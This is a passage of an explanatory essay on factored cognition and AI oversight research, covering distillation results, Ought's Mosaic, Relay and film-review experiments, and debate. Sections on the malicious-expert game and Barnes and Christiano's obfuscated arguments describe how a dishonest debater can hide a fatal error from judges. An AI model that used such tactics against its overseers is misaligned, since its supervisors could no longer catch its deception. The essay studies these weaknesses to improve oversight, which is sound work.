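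A distilled model can outperform the slow procedure in this way because its training data is filtered. Language models often favour a response because of its position, so Yu and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders and trained the distilled model only on those with the same winner each time. The distilled model's verdict changed with the order in 12.2 percent of cases, compared with 30.4 percent for the slow procedure.

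Some of the gains in the table would have appeared without any slow procedure. When Yu and colleagues applied the same filter to the model's direct answers on the last-letter task and trained on those, accuracy rose from 30.0 to 69.5 percent, more than half of the improvement to 98.0 percent. On the coin task, training on filtered direct answers brought no improvement, so the gain depended on the slow procedure.

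Distillation failed most clearly on mathematics. About 57 percent of the answers in the training data were correct, yet the distilled model solved only 7 percent of the test problems, no better than a model that had never reasoned step by step. Bad training answers can't explain a gap that large. More likely, the model needs to write down intermediate results before it can use them. But the 2018 network learned to follow 63 notes in one step, so a long chain of operations doesn't rule out distillation. That network was trained on millions of generated answers that all followed a single rule, whereas Yu and colleagues had 7,461 answers to varied word problems. Their experiment does not separate the effect of the missing steps from that of the small dataset.

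*AgentArk* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) kept the reasoning in the training data. It distilled debates in which five copies of a model read one another's reasoning and revised their answers. Every copy worked on the whole problem rather than a part of it. On average, the trained models did 4.8 percent better than a single model and slightly worse than the full debate. Gains averaged 4 to 6 percent on the kind of task used in training and 1 to 3 percent on other kinds. They were smallest on medical questions that depend mainly on knowledge. In a pilot study, training on final answers alone could overfit to particular tasks. Rewarding individual reasoning steps gave the most consistent gains.

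In *SMAGDi*, Aluru, Malik and Patankar (2025) compressed a five-agent debate system with 40 billion parameters into a 6-billion-parameter model that splits questions and then solves them. The smaller model kept 88 percent of the larger system's accuracy, but that figure alone doesn't show that it kept the debate system's advantage over a single agent. If the debate system had scored 80 percent, the smaller model would score about 70, and a single agent from the original group might do as well.

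### Training models to split

Some recent methods still move from easy problems to hard ones but no longer combine solutions to the parts of a problem. Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025), in *LADDER*, had a model write easier variants of difficult integrals, then easier variants of those, and trained it on the whole collection. The accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, rose from 1 to 82 percent on undergraduate integrals. The training signal came from checking each solution numerically, so the method needs a reliable outside test, which amplification was meant to work without.

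The model also did not reliably generate easier problems. In one of the paper's examples, the original integrand, (x² + 1)/(x⁴ + 2x² + 1), simplifies to 1/(x² + 1), a standard textbook case, but the first "simpler" variant, x²/(x⁴ + 1), is considerably harder to integrate. Simonds and Yoshiyama reported that about 8 percent of the variants in their Llama experiments were effectively unsolvable. Unsolved variants earned no reward, so the mistakes wasted computation without teaching the model anything false.

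Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability*, trained models to split problems as well as solve them. A model divides a competition mathematics problem into at least three subproblems, solves them in order, and then answers the original problem, which it can see throughout. During training, it tries four splits per problem and eight solutions per split. A solution earns a reward if its final answer is correct. A split earns a reward if at least one of its solutions is correct, or if none of the four splits leads to a correct solution. The training does not check the subanswers separately.

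Before this training, the models did worse with splitting. Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, averaged 42.7 percent on four benchmarks with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 40.2 percent with splitting. After training, it scored 46.1 percent with splitting, while a copy trained on ordinary reasoning scored 37.5 percent. Most of that 8.6-point gap comes from the copy getting worse during training, and splitting gained only 3.4 points over the original model's step-by-step score. With longer training on harder problems, the gap shrank to 1.4 points, with splitting at 51.3 percent and ordinary reasoning at 49.9. Splitting had a larger advantage, 81.6 to 76.9 percent, when the model got 32 attempts at each problem and needed only one correct answer.

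Without the minimum of three subproblems, the model gradually stopped producing useful subproblems during training and went back to solving each problem directly.

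## Ought's experiments on producing answers in pieces, 2018–2019

In late 2018 Ought ran two sets of trials in which people produced answers in pieces. In Mosaic, participants answered reading questions by breaking them into a tree of smaller questions, and in Relay, programmers took ten-minute turns on mathematical puzzles. Ought's earlier tests were informal, with one person writing every question and answer in a tree. Because that person remembered the whole task while working on each part, the tests could not show how much harder the work becomes when different people do the parts.

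### How Mosaic worked

Mosaic was a web app that showed each participant one *workspace* at a time. A workspace contained a question, a scratchpad for notes, and any answers to earlier subquestions. The participant could answer the question, add notes, or ask subquestions, each of which opened a new workspace for someone else.

Some questions concern texts too long to paste into a workspace. For these, Ought used *pointers*, short references that a participant could open or pass on unopened. For example, someone could ask why the main character of a novel crashes a car and attach a pointer to the novel.

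Suppose the question is why the narrator of a 700-word story refuses an invitation. Nobody can read the whole story in a 90-second visit, so the first participant might ask which paragraphs mention the invitation, and then what reason each one suggests for the refusal. Other people would each read one paragraph, and someone would return to the first workspace once their answers had arrived.

Ought planned for a human manager to assign tasks to about five participants. This was harder for the manager than expected, so Ought built an automatic scheduler. The scheduler prevented two people from working in the same workspace at once, spread work evenly across the main questions, and assigned people to unfinished subquestions before the parent question.

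Each workspace also had a time budget, which participants could divide among subquestions. With a budget of 30 minutes, the first participant might spend 90 seconds, give 9 minutes to each of three subquestions, and keep 90 seconds for reading the answers. The people who received the subquestions would divide their 9 minutes in the same way. The total budget limits the size of the tree, and the limit on each visit restricts how much one person can take in. Mosaic could also cap the number of characters that entered and left a workspace.

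Ought also added oracles, participants who were fully informed. In the example, an oracle could immediately name the paragraphs that mention the invitation, since people could clearly find them by checking one paragraph at a time. The other participants could then spend their time on the harder task of working out the narrator's motive from scattered remarks.

### Seven hours of reading questions

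Ought held seven one-hour sessions online over two months, each with 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and similar organisations. In six of the sessions, participants answered reading questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. They usually had 90 seconds per workspace, and only the last session had no time limit. They spent part of each hour discussing problems and strategies. In the second session, they worked on five SAT questions, each with its own tree.

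In early internal trials, Ought asked participants to limit themselves voluntarily, for instance by not using all their time. It later dropped this request and let them do anything the software allowed, which made the task simpler to explain. It also came to prefer a fairly stable group of participants who could build skill over several weeks.

The group still lacked shared habits. For example, participants had not settled whether to use the whole time budget for their branch or give back time they could not use well. This was hard to judge because they couldn't see whether the time would be more useful on another branch. They proposed rules, but were not following them consistently by the end of the seven sessions.

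The participants finished only a few of the questions they attempted. Splitting up a question made it take about twelve times as long to answer, or at least one to two hours, but each session lasted only an hour. If Ought was measuring elapsed time while several people worked at once, the total hours of work were higher still.

Small groups also make it hard to keep people from learning about the whole task. If eight people spend half of a one-hour session on 90-second visits, they make 160 visits. If those are spread evenly over five questions, each person visits each question's tree four times. Unless the scheduler keeps people away from trees they have already worked on, they may learn a good deal about a passage from several small views of it. Success would then be weaker evidence for splitting than success with a new person in every workspace.

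Ought tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that the same participants could learn to solve SAT reading questions reliably with more practice and more time per question, but the sessions had produced too few finished answers to test this. Ought also thought the trials had probably not yet reached the hardest part of the problem.

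Andreas Stuhlmüller, a co-founder of Ought, later explained that the trials were meant to improve the experimental setup, which changed a lot from week to week. He thought it would have been a mistake to run any of the early versions on a larger scale. This is a reasonable way to develop an experiment, but the seven sessions can't be treated as a single measurement under fixed conditions.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

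Buck Shlegeris suggested Relay, a game in which programmers work one after another on a single hard problem, each contributing ten minutes and then leaving. It had no tree structure. Ben Goldhaber built the software for Ought and ran the game from September to November 2018 to see what ways of dividing the work people would invent.

The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require both mathematics and programming. One of the simpler puzzles is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. For 5 there are six ways, from 4 + 1 to 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1. For 100 there are about 190 million, so it helps to find a rule instead of listing them.

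Let *w*(*n*, *m*) be the number of ways to write *n* as a sum of positive integers no larger than *m*. Every such sum either contains *m* or doesn't, so *w*(*n*, *m*) = *w*(*n*, *m* − 1) + *w*(*n* − *m*, *m*). The answer to the puzzle is *w*(100, 99). One player could find this rule and the next could program it without knowing why it works, which is the kind of handoff Ought hoped to see.

The first player received only the puzzle. Later players also got a shared document with everyone's notes and an editor with the code so far. The game ended when Project Euler accepted a player's answer. Relay limited each player's time but not what they could read, and it left the players to decide whether to split the puzzle into parts.

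In December 2018 Ought reported that 98 people had signed up and taken 281 turns on 40 problems, for a total of about 47 hours. A fuller report by Goldhaber and Owain Evans, which LessWrong's *Ought* page dates to July 2020, gives figures of 103 volunteers and 48 hours. The main result in both reports is that players solved 4 of the 40 problems.

The organisers estimated that a player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a problem. The table shows four of the relays, with working time calculated at ten minutes per turn.

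| Problem | Length of relay | Working time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize Strings | 3 turns | 30 minutes | Solved |
| Empty Chairs | 7 players | 1 hour 10 minutes | Unsolved, with significant progress |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 turns | 2 hours 10 minutes | Unsolved, with an answer wrong by 0.00000001 |
| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 players | 6 hours 50 minutes | Unsolved, with a one-line bug in the code |

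Prize Strings took no longer than one person might have needed. The Blancmange puzzle requires an area to eight decimal places, and the players' answer was off by one in the last digit. The longest relay took more than four times the upper estimate of the time one person would need, and still failed.

In that puzzle, players had to count the numbers below 10⁴⁰ that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and whose neighbouring digits differ by one. Their program recorded which digits had appeared so far. One line marked the first digit as absent when it should have been present, and the mistake was still there when the forty-first player finished.

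A small test could have exposed the error. Exactly one ten-digit number, 9876543210, meets both conditions, and a program that never registers the opening 9 will reject it. Such a test takes a few minutes to write and requires only the puzzle's definition, while finding the faulty line by reading the code requires understanding the program as well. Ought thought three strategies had helped: creating tests for each part, spending some of each turn simplifying the material for the next player, and keeping a task list that showed which items were ready to do and which were still too vague.

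A player in several relays said the notes mattered a great deal. Sometimes the player opened a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the puzzle and the notes took the whole ten minutes. Progress was best when an earlier player had left a well-defined job. On one puzzle about prime numbers, that job was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime, which the player could do in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle.

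As the documents grew, players struck out dead ends and labeled notes with square brackets so that later players could see what to skip. On a puzzle called Prime Triples Geometric Sequence, some players spent entire turns tidying the notes and writing down next steps. This work was coordination overhead, but without it every later player would have had to work through disorganized notes.

### Why so few relays succeeded

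The success rate was low partly because most puzzles received little work. The 281 turns come to about seven per problem, or 70 minutes, which is less than the upper estimate for one person. Fifteen of the problems had no more than four turns, or 40 minutes. A single programmer who stopped after 40 minutes would also have left many of these puzzles unsolved, so solving 4 in 40 is weak evidence about the effect of splitting up the work.

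Even with more time, several other causes would be hard to separate:

- **Inexperience.** Most of the volunteers took only a few turns, so many never learned to prepare the ground for the next person.
- **Uneven skill.** One weak player's turn can leave behind an error or a misleading plan for everyone who follows.
- **Poor tools.** The shared document showed everything at once. Goldhaber concluded that players needed a way to hide details from those who came later and show them only what they needed.
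- **Splitting itself.** Some jobs may require one person to understand several parts together. Looking for the bug in the 41-player relay seems to have been one, although a good test might have removed the need.

Ought did not systematically run a baseline in which individuals worked without the ten-minute limit, and had only its estimates of solo times. Such a baseline would have distinguished the puzzles that nobody could solve alone from those that the ten-minute turns made harder. The organisers concluded that relays of inexperienced players were "probably" less efficient than individuals at these puzzles, and that practice might narrow the gap.

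They also kept every turn at ten minutes. Shlegeris had wondered how the slowdown would depend on turn length, since ten-second turns seem hopeless and two-week turns seem fairly easy. Runs with turns of 5, 10 and 20 minutes could have shown whether the slowdown shrinks steadily as turns get longer or drops sharply once people have time to read the notes and still do some work.

Ought began using small teams instead of strangers at the end of 2018, which addressed two of the possible causes. By 2020 it had decided not to continue Relay for the time being. Goldhaber thought the trials had taught him more about designing software and handoffs than about factored cognition. His main advice was to decide what a subtask should return before deciding how to do it. For the prime-number job, that would mean specifying a function that takes a number and returns yes or no, so that the person writing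 it and the person using it don't need to know each other's work.

### Why Ought stopped asking for answers

In March 2019, Ought moved from factored generation to factored evaluation. In Ought's example, a participant in a generation trial might have to list all the nouns in a sentence, while a participant in an evaluation trial would choose the better of two proposed answers, such as "dog" and "cat".

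The most practical of Ought's four reasons for the change came from its own trials, where any task of interesting complexity needed an extremely large tree. Ought's plans for language show how a tree can grow that large. SAT participants could rely on knowing English, but Ought eventually wanted a method that would also work for a language none of them knew. One idea from its 2018 talk was to build up the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of all pairs of its phrases. A 20-word sentence contains 210 unbroken phrases, counting single words and the whole sentence, and these form 21,945 pairs. At 90 seconds per pair, one sentence would take nearly 550 hours.

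Ought accepted such large trees in principle, because a trained model would eventually replace them. But people had to carry out the human trials in full. Oracles could cut off large branches, provided that someone chose the right ones. Ought considered giving this choice to an adversary, who would win by finding a branch where splitting fails. An expert would then defend answers while an opponent looked for weak points, which is close to factored evaluation. Trees in the later evaluation trials still grew very large.

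Another reason was that experts can already answer many questions well. Having a group of participants who each work for ten minutes reproduce an expert's answer from scratch wastes that ability. Similarly, an AI system trained end-to-end could keep producing answers by whatever method works best, as long as people can reliably judge them.

Ought also argued that judging an answer is often easier than producing one. Anyone can check a completed Sudoku by looking for repeated digits in each row, column and box, while filling in the grid may take an hour. The difference in effort varies with the task. To confirm that a list of the nouns in a sentence is complete, a judge has to go through the whole sentence, which is most of the work of making the list.

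The remaining reason concerned training. Factored generation produces examples for a model to imitate, but a model that can't copy them exactly will make mistakes, and the examples alone don't show which mistakes are worse. If the correct list is "dog, garden, ball", a model might return "dog, garden" or "dog, garden, quickly", and developers need a further rule to rank the two. A judgement between answers gives that ranking directly, and developers can use it as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores instead of examples. Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* (2019) describes factored evaluation as amplification with reinforcement learning in the distillation step. Stuhlmüller thought imitation was easier to explain, but that systems would probably need reinforcement learning to compete with those trained in other ways.

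## Ought's experiments on judging answers in pieces, 2019–2020

After switching to factored evaluation, Ought ran a question-and-answer game in 2019 and then an experiment with short written arguments about film reviews.

### The game with a malicious expert

In the game, Ought asked a *judge* what a reviewer for the music website Pitchfork thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, a little over 100 words, so could never read the whole review. Two experts who had read it each proposed an answer. One was honest, and the other tried to get the judge to accept a plausible but wrong answer. Neither could lie about what the review said or where a quote came from, so the quotes were the only facts the judge could rely on.

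The judge could ask up to six follow-up questions before choosing. Each question started a new game, in which the experts gave competing answers and a different judge, who could also ask questions, decided which was honest. A branch ended when a judge chose without asking anything.

Suppose the honest expert says the reviewer was bored by the album, and the malicious one says the reviewer admired it. The first judge might ask what the reviewer thought of the singing. One expert answers "lifeless" and the other "restrained", each with a quote, and a second judge chooses between them. The first judge receives the chosen answer and can ask another question. If this works, someone who has read almost none of the review can still reject a false account of it.

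In October 2019 Ought reported that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably. It had expected good strategies to emerge as people played, received feedback and tried to win. Many of these strategies suited only Pitchfork reviews or the exact rules of the game, and Ought wanted ones that would also work for open-ended questions about policy or careers. It concluded that a few people, ideally with a background in probability and logic, needed to concentrate on strategy.

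Some participants and staff wrote strategies down. In one strategy, the judge always asks the experts what procedure to use for choosing between the answers, and then follows it. In another, each expert sets out a complete argument in a standard format at the start, and judges check the two arguments. Ought thought none of these strategies was sufficient by itself, though the second is close to what it tried next.

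Simple mistakes were another problem. Even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or a passage, and because judges relied on the answers from the games below them, one mistake could let the malicious expert win the top-level game. Ought began to look at ensembling the answers to each subtask.

The trees also grew too large to finish. If the first judge asks six questions and each of the next six judges does the same, the tree has 42 subquestions after two levels, and a third level adds 216. In the extreme case Ought described, a tree reached 42 subquestions. Twenty-two participants worked on 195 assignments in that tree for over two months without answering the main question.

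Ought introduced a version called Most Interesting Branch so that games would finish. The two experts agreed to explore a single path down the tree, and each accepted the other's answers everywhere else. This needs only one judge per level. But the honest expert has to know which path leads to the lie, and later work on debate showed how important this knowledge is.

### Arguments about film reviews

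For its next experiment, published in January 2020, Ought removed the open-ended questioning and had experts write the whole argument in advance. An expert read a randomly chosen review by the film critic Roger Ebert and made a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90 percent confident that the claim was true or that it was false, and this verdict served as the correct answer. The same expert then built an argument for the claim, even if it was false. A second expert, who had also read the review, chose quotes to rebut each step.

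Every argument, or *claim tree*, came in three versions:

- At depth 0, judges saw the main claim with no evidence.
- At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotes for and against it.
- At depth 2, the claim rested on subclaims, and each subclaim had its own quotes for and against.

Each judge saw one step at a time. At the top of a depth-2 tree, the judge estimated how likely the main claim was to be true, assuming the subclaims were true. Other judges each read one subclaim with its quotes and estimated how likely it was to be true. The supporting quotes could total up to 200 characters and the rebuttal quotes another 200, while a whole review could be 5,000 characters long. This restriction was the main difference from *debate*, a 2018 proposal for supervising AI in which two systems argue before a human judge, who usually sees the entire exchange.

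Ought made 51 trees and analysed the 49 that had at least four judgments on every step. Of these, 24 had true main claims and 25 had false ones. The judges gave 2,722 estimates, of which 826 were for depth 0, 344 for depth 1 and 1,552 for depth 2. The depth-2 trees had 4.2 steps on average.

To turn these estimates into a verdict, Ought reduced the judgments on each step to one number by taking a chosen percentile. For judgments of 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent, for example, the 25th percentile is 17.5. A low percentile gives more weight to the sceptical judges. A step passed if this number was above a chosen threshold, and a claim passed only if all its steps did. With a threshold of 50, a claim whose steps score 80, 85, 90 and 20 fails, although the scores average about 69.

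This weakest-link rule makes sense if the argument needs every step, but it is too strict if the subclaims are separate pieces of evidence, since a claim with three good reasons and one bad one may well be true. Ought tolerated rejecting some true claims because it cared most about not accepting false ones.

### What the judges got right

The table gives the results with the percentile and threshold that Ought found best for each depth. *Precision* is the share of accepted claims that were true, *recall* is the share of true claims that the method accepted, and *accuracy* is the share of all claims that it classified correctly.

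| Depth | Percentile | Threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72nd | 59% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 30th | 69% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1st | 23% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51, so they seem to include the two trees that Ought left out of the rest of its analysis.

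A rule that rejected every claim would have an accuracy of 0.51. At depth 2, the judges got nine more of the 49 claims right than this rule would have. They accepted only one false claim but rejected more than half of the true ones.

Even these modest figures are optimistic, because Ought chose the percentile and threshold after seeing the data. For each depth, it picked the combination with the highest recall that kept precision above 80 percent. With thousands of combinations and only about 50 claims, the chosen one partly fits chance patterns in this set and would probably do worse on new claims.

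The depth-0 row shows that such a search can find high precision by chance. Those judges had no evidence, and when they had to guess whether each claim was true, they were right on 20 of the 51. The search still found a setting with perfect precision, because only two claims passed and both happened to be true.

At depth 2, raising the threshold from 23 to 29 percent, still with the 1st percentile, changed little, with precision at 0.90, recall at 0.38 and accuracy at 0.67. Other settings gave quite different results. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 percent, which might have seemed a natural choice beforehand, precision fell to 0.60 and accuracy to 0.59, while recall rose to 0.50. With the median and a threshold of 75 percent, precision was 0.60, recall was 0.25 and accuracy was 0.55, only two more claims judged correctly than if every claim had been rejected. Ought had set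 a threshold in advance from earlier work, but its setup had changed too much for that threshold to be useful.

The best setting is peculiar because one sceptical judge could make a step fail, and with it the whole claim. With seven or eight judges on a step, the 1st percentile is almost the same as the lowest judgment. For an average depth-2 claim to pass, none of its about 32 judgments could fall much below 23 percent. Ought did not fix the number of judges per step, so claims with more judges had more chances to fail under this setting.

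The experiment could not show whether depth 2 was better than depth 1. The judges classified 34 of 49 claims correctly at depth 2 and 33 of 51 at depth 1. With samples this small, chance alone typically moves each accuracy figure by about 7 percentage points, more than the gap between them. The setup also favoured depth 2. Ought had told its experts to choose claims that suited depth-2 trees, and the judges at the top of those trees could read up to 400 characters of subclaims instead of 200 characters of quotes.

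The estimates for individual steps give better evidence that the judges could partly distinguish false claims from true ones. Ought took the 25th percentile of the judgments for each step. At least one step fell below 25 percent in nine of the trees for false claims, but in only one of the trees for true claims. Such a low step was therefore a good sign that a claim was false. Its absence was little evidence that a claim was true, because the other 16 false claims had no such step.

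Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and they tended to believe what they read. For most steps the average judgment was above 50 percent, even when the expert had written the claim to be false. Many judges also saw several steps of the same tree. Ought tried to avoid this, but it didn't have enough participants to use a new person each time. It discarded judgments from people who said that what they had already seen had influenced them.

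Ought did not report how well ordinary participants did after reading the whole review, so it is hard to say how many of the errors came from the narrow view. Some probably had other causes. Ought examined twelve true claims that failed under the middle setting, with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50, and found that the truth of five was ambiguous. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed substantially to eight of the twelve failures. Readers with the full text might have disagreed about some of these claims too.

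### When the rest of the text cancels a quote

The false claims that passed are more informative about splitting. One was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The expert supported it with two quotes from Ebert's review, which described the activists as "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film as being about "slumming brats". Someone who sees only these words may well picture teenagers. Anyone who read the whole review could tell that Ebert meant immature people in their twenties, for instance because one of the activists was a college graduate.

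Ought expressed the pattern in probabilities, where *S* is the false claim, *q* is the quote and *t* is the full text of the review. The quote alone makes the claim look likely, with P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but the full text makes it very unlikely, with P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1. The second expert knew this but could quote only 200 characters to show it. Sometimes 300 characters would have been enough, but in other reviews the relevant remarks were scattered throughout the text.

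A calculation with invented numbers shows why one good quote may not help much. To lower the claim's probability from 0.6 (odds of 3 to 2) to 0.1 (odds of 1 to 9), the rest of the review has to reduce the odds by a factor of 13.5. If it does so through six independent remarks of equal weight, each remark reduces the odds by a factor of about 1.54. A rebuttal with room for one of them lowers the judge's estimate from 0.60 to 0.49, and a rebuttal with room for two lowers it to 0.39. Both estimates are far above the 23 percent threshold in Ought's best setting, so the claim would pass even though every judge reasoned correctly from what was on the screen.

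Missing evidence is even harder to quote than scattered evidence. Another claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film made political statements, that the reviewer emphasised them, and that the reviewer was excited to see the film spread, but the reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges overlooked that none of the subclaims linked the excitement to the politics. No sentence in the review stated that this link was missing. In eight of the nine false claims Ought examined, judges had failed to notice that part of the claim had no support.

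The same loss of context can make a true claim fail. One reviewer never called the film good, but spent a paragraph describing the heroine's bad days with obvious affection, such as when a stranger in a bar spoils the plot of her new book. The paragraph was favourable as a whole, but no single sentence in it was, so an expert limited to short quotes could not show that the reviewer liked the film.

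Ought proposed to let rebuttals be claims with evidence of their own. The second expert could then have written that the activists were adults, and separate judges could have checked the remarks that supported this. The judge of the original step would have received one short sentence summing up what those remarks showed together. This seems to suit the activists' age, which is a fact that someone can state and check. It would less clearly work for irony or affection, because each judge of a single remark would see very little of either. Ought had not tried it, so the experiment shows how much context short quotes lose, but it does not show that a better-designed tree must lose it too.

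### When nobody can find the mistake

In the activists case, the second expert knew what was wrong with the argument. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) described a worse situation, in which an honest expert knows the conclusion is false but cannot find the bad step either. They had tested debate on physics questions, with people as debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could avoid precise answers and steer away from the weak parts of an argument, so their rules had the debaters break each answer into smaller claims and follow one disputed claim to the next level, much as in Most Interesting Branch. They found a dishonest debater could often build an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

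Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is known not to be prime, although nobody could find its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to show that it has no prime factors picks a number *X* and claims that there is no factor below *X* and none above it. The honest debater can prove with a quick test that at least one of these claims is wrong, but can't tell which without knowing where the factors are. If the honest debater guesses, the opponent splits the chosen range again, and the debate will almost certainly end at a small range that contains no factor.

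Barnes and Christiano also gave a recipe from formal logic that works for any false statement *F*. The debater picks some statement *B* that is about as likely to be true as false, and then makes two claims:

1. *B* implies *F*.
2. If *B* implies *F*, then *F* is true.

In logic, an implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Exactly one of the two claims is therefore false, the first if *B* is true and the second if *B* is false. Nobody can tell which without knowing whether *B* is true. The debater can defend each claim in the same way with a new uncertain statement. A true claim always splits into two true ones, so the argument doubles each round but still contains only one error. After ten rounds it has 1,024 parts, and someone who checks one at random will find it correct 1,023 times out of 1,024.

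A judge who distrusted all long arguments would also reject correct ones, which can look the same as flawed ones. In both cases, one debater says that the argument is sound, and the other says that it must contain an error but can't point to it. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for their physics questions, they reached about 30 claims with less than half of the tree complete. To favour the honest side at the end of a branch, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect. Ought's judges fell far short of that, and on average thought most false claims were more likely true than not.

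The honest debater might instead argue that the opponent's argument is of this suspicious kind. For RSA-2048 that would probably work, and Barnes and Christiano did not think their example would be a problem in practice. The physics arguments were harder to expose. An experienced physicist may feel that an approach to a problem will get messy, but that feeling comes from having solved many problems, and it is hard to prove to a judge who hasn't. The evidence for this is limited, because the examples came from one set of physics questions and the researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors.

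Checking every step would expose an obfuscated argument if the judges recognise the bad step when they see it. Ought had every step of its claim trees checked, which was practical because there were only about four. Barnes and Christiano pointed out that anyone able to check an argument with thousands of steps doesn't need a debate, since the debaters can write out their whole arguments for a checker to read. They expected the same difficulty in amplification when a decomposition contains questions that the model can't answer. So even if people could understand each step of an argument, someone would still have to know which steps to check.

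Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) proposed a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. A prover splits a claim into parts, and an estimator gives each part a probability. The prover earns more only by identifying a probability as too high or too low, so it gains almost nothing from a false argument if neither player can find the flaw. The mathematical guarantee, corrected in a 2026 revision, covers honest arguments only if small changes in the parts' probabilities can't greatly change the conclusion. The method may therefore reject a correct argument that depends delicately on many steps.

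### The deeper trees

Ought hoped to show that accuracy improves with depth. It expected trees of depth 5 to work for more kinds of claims than trees of depth 2, and it eventually wanted to judge claims about whole collections of books. It published no results from the deeper trees. Ought later wrote that it had ended the factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019, before the report on the film reviews came out. It then turned to software for forecasting and research. In August 2022 someone asked whether anybody was still studying factored cognition apart from its use in that software. Ought replied that it was not sure, then named a few interested researchers at other organisations.

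Evans (2020) announced the film-review results on the forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. About three years later, the computer engineer Wei Dai commented on the post that the experiments did not seem very conclusive and that he could find nothing more recent. He asked whether anyone knew "the story of what happened" and what it implied for alignment schemes based on factored cognition. His was still the only comment in September 2025.

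## The dispute over tasks that resist division

Ought stopped its human trials before they could settle whether people can split hard problems, so the two sides have argued mostly from examples and thought experiments. Sceptics hold that finding the right split is most of the work of solving a problem, and that short messages can't pass on an understanding built up over months. Defenders reply that a large enough tree of workers could both find the split and pass on the understanding, if the workers knew how to use it.

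### Mathematicians who live for one day

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a system made of copies of one clever agent that has learned little mathematics. Each copy runs for at most a day, starting with arithmetic and reaching algebra by the evening. Yudkowsky asked how any number of these copies could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives (how fast a slope is changing) without calculating the full table of them.

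He chose this example because no everyday comparison explains Hessian-free optimisation well enough for an engineer to build something with it. A teacher can describe a second derivative as acceleration, but an engineer who needs the method has to know calculus. An agent that has only one day, and spends it getting from arithmetic to algebra, will never learn calculus.

The copies could still produce the method by following rules they don't understand. In the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese produces good Chinese answers by following written instructions for manipulating symbols. Yudkowsky pointed out that this person couldn't use the room to order a dish they like. Similarly, the good intentions of a tree's members might not affect what the tree does. That would defeat the purpose of splitting work to supervise it, because people could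 approve every step without knowing what the steps did together.

Christiano replied within the post and agreed that most of these difficulties were real. He accepted that amplification can't do better than one person who thinks for as long as they like, but he expected even people with little time to reach good enough answers eventually. On safety, he argued that systems go wrong because of specific optimisation pressures, and that developers could add capability in stages without introducing those pressures. He thought the two men disagreed about how far mental work can be split, and wanted to test the question on simple tasks.

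The comments below the post also discussed how long each agent works. In replies that appear to be Christiano's, he asked whether 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, would really fail to match one scientist working for a year. The commenter he was answering thought they might well succeed, since they would have some 1,900 years of labour between them, but doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, even with about 40,000 times as many working hours. The cases differ because each scientist must first read what earlier ones found. If that takes a day or two, someone with a week has several days left for new work, while someone with ten minutes never finishes reading.

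Christiano proposed splitting the knowledge as well. If a theory has to satisfy two conditions, one person can keep track of the first and someone else the second, so nobody needs to keep the whole theory in mind. He argued that this works for anything people can write down formally, including calculus, and that intuition mainly helps people reach the same conclusions faster. The Equational Theories Project supports his argument as far as checking goes, since its contributors could rely on proofs they had never read. Inventing a theory is harder to divide this way, because there is no formal version to split up until someone has invented it.

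Christiano also predicted that within one or two years people with moderate training would show they could break up tasks like this one. When a reader asked about the prediction two years later, he said progress had been much slower than he had hoped. He pointed to work on physics problems, which he considered easier than Yudkowsky's example.

### What working in a company shows

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that the answer was already clear from ordinary working life. He called the unlimited tree an infinite bureaucracy and guessed that anyone who had worked in a company of more than a dozen people would know how badly people split mental work. He warned that his account was deliberately one-sided and harsher than his considered opinion. A participant in Ought's Relay trials had told him that puzzles tended to be solved by someone who ignored the notes and did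 the whole puzzle in one turn.

One of Wentworth's examples is a contract written by a business owner who knows what the company needs and a lawyer who knows the law. He expected an owner who was also an expert in contracts to get a better one, even though such pairs have had centuries of practice and a lot of money at stake. The problem is probably that the owner can't tell which facts about the business matter legally, and the lawyer doesn't know the business well enough to ask about them.

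A commenter who had worked on engineering teams described a similar problem. Ten people could design a better device than any one of them, but only by constantly explaining things to each other, until each understood much of what the others were doing. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser was to change an algorithm. In a strict tree, a person asked about the laser would look for a better laser. The commenter thought replacing the ten people with a hundred who each spent a tenth of the time would make the project collapse.

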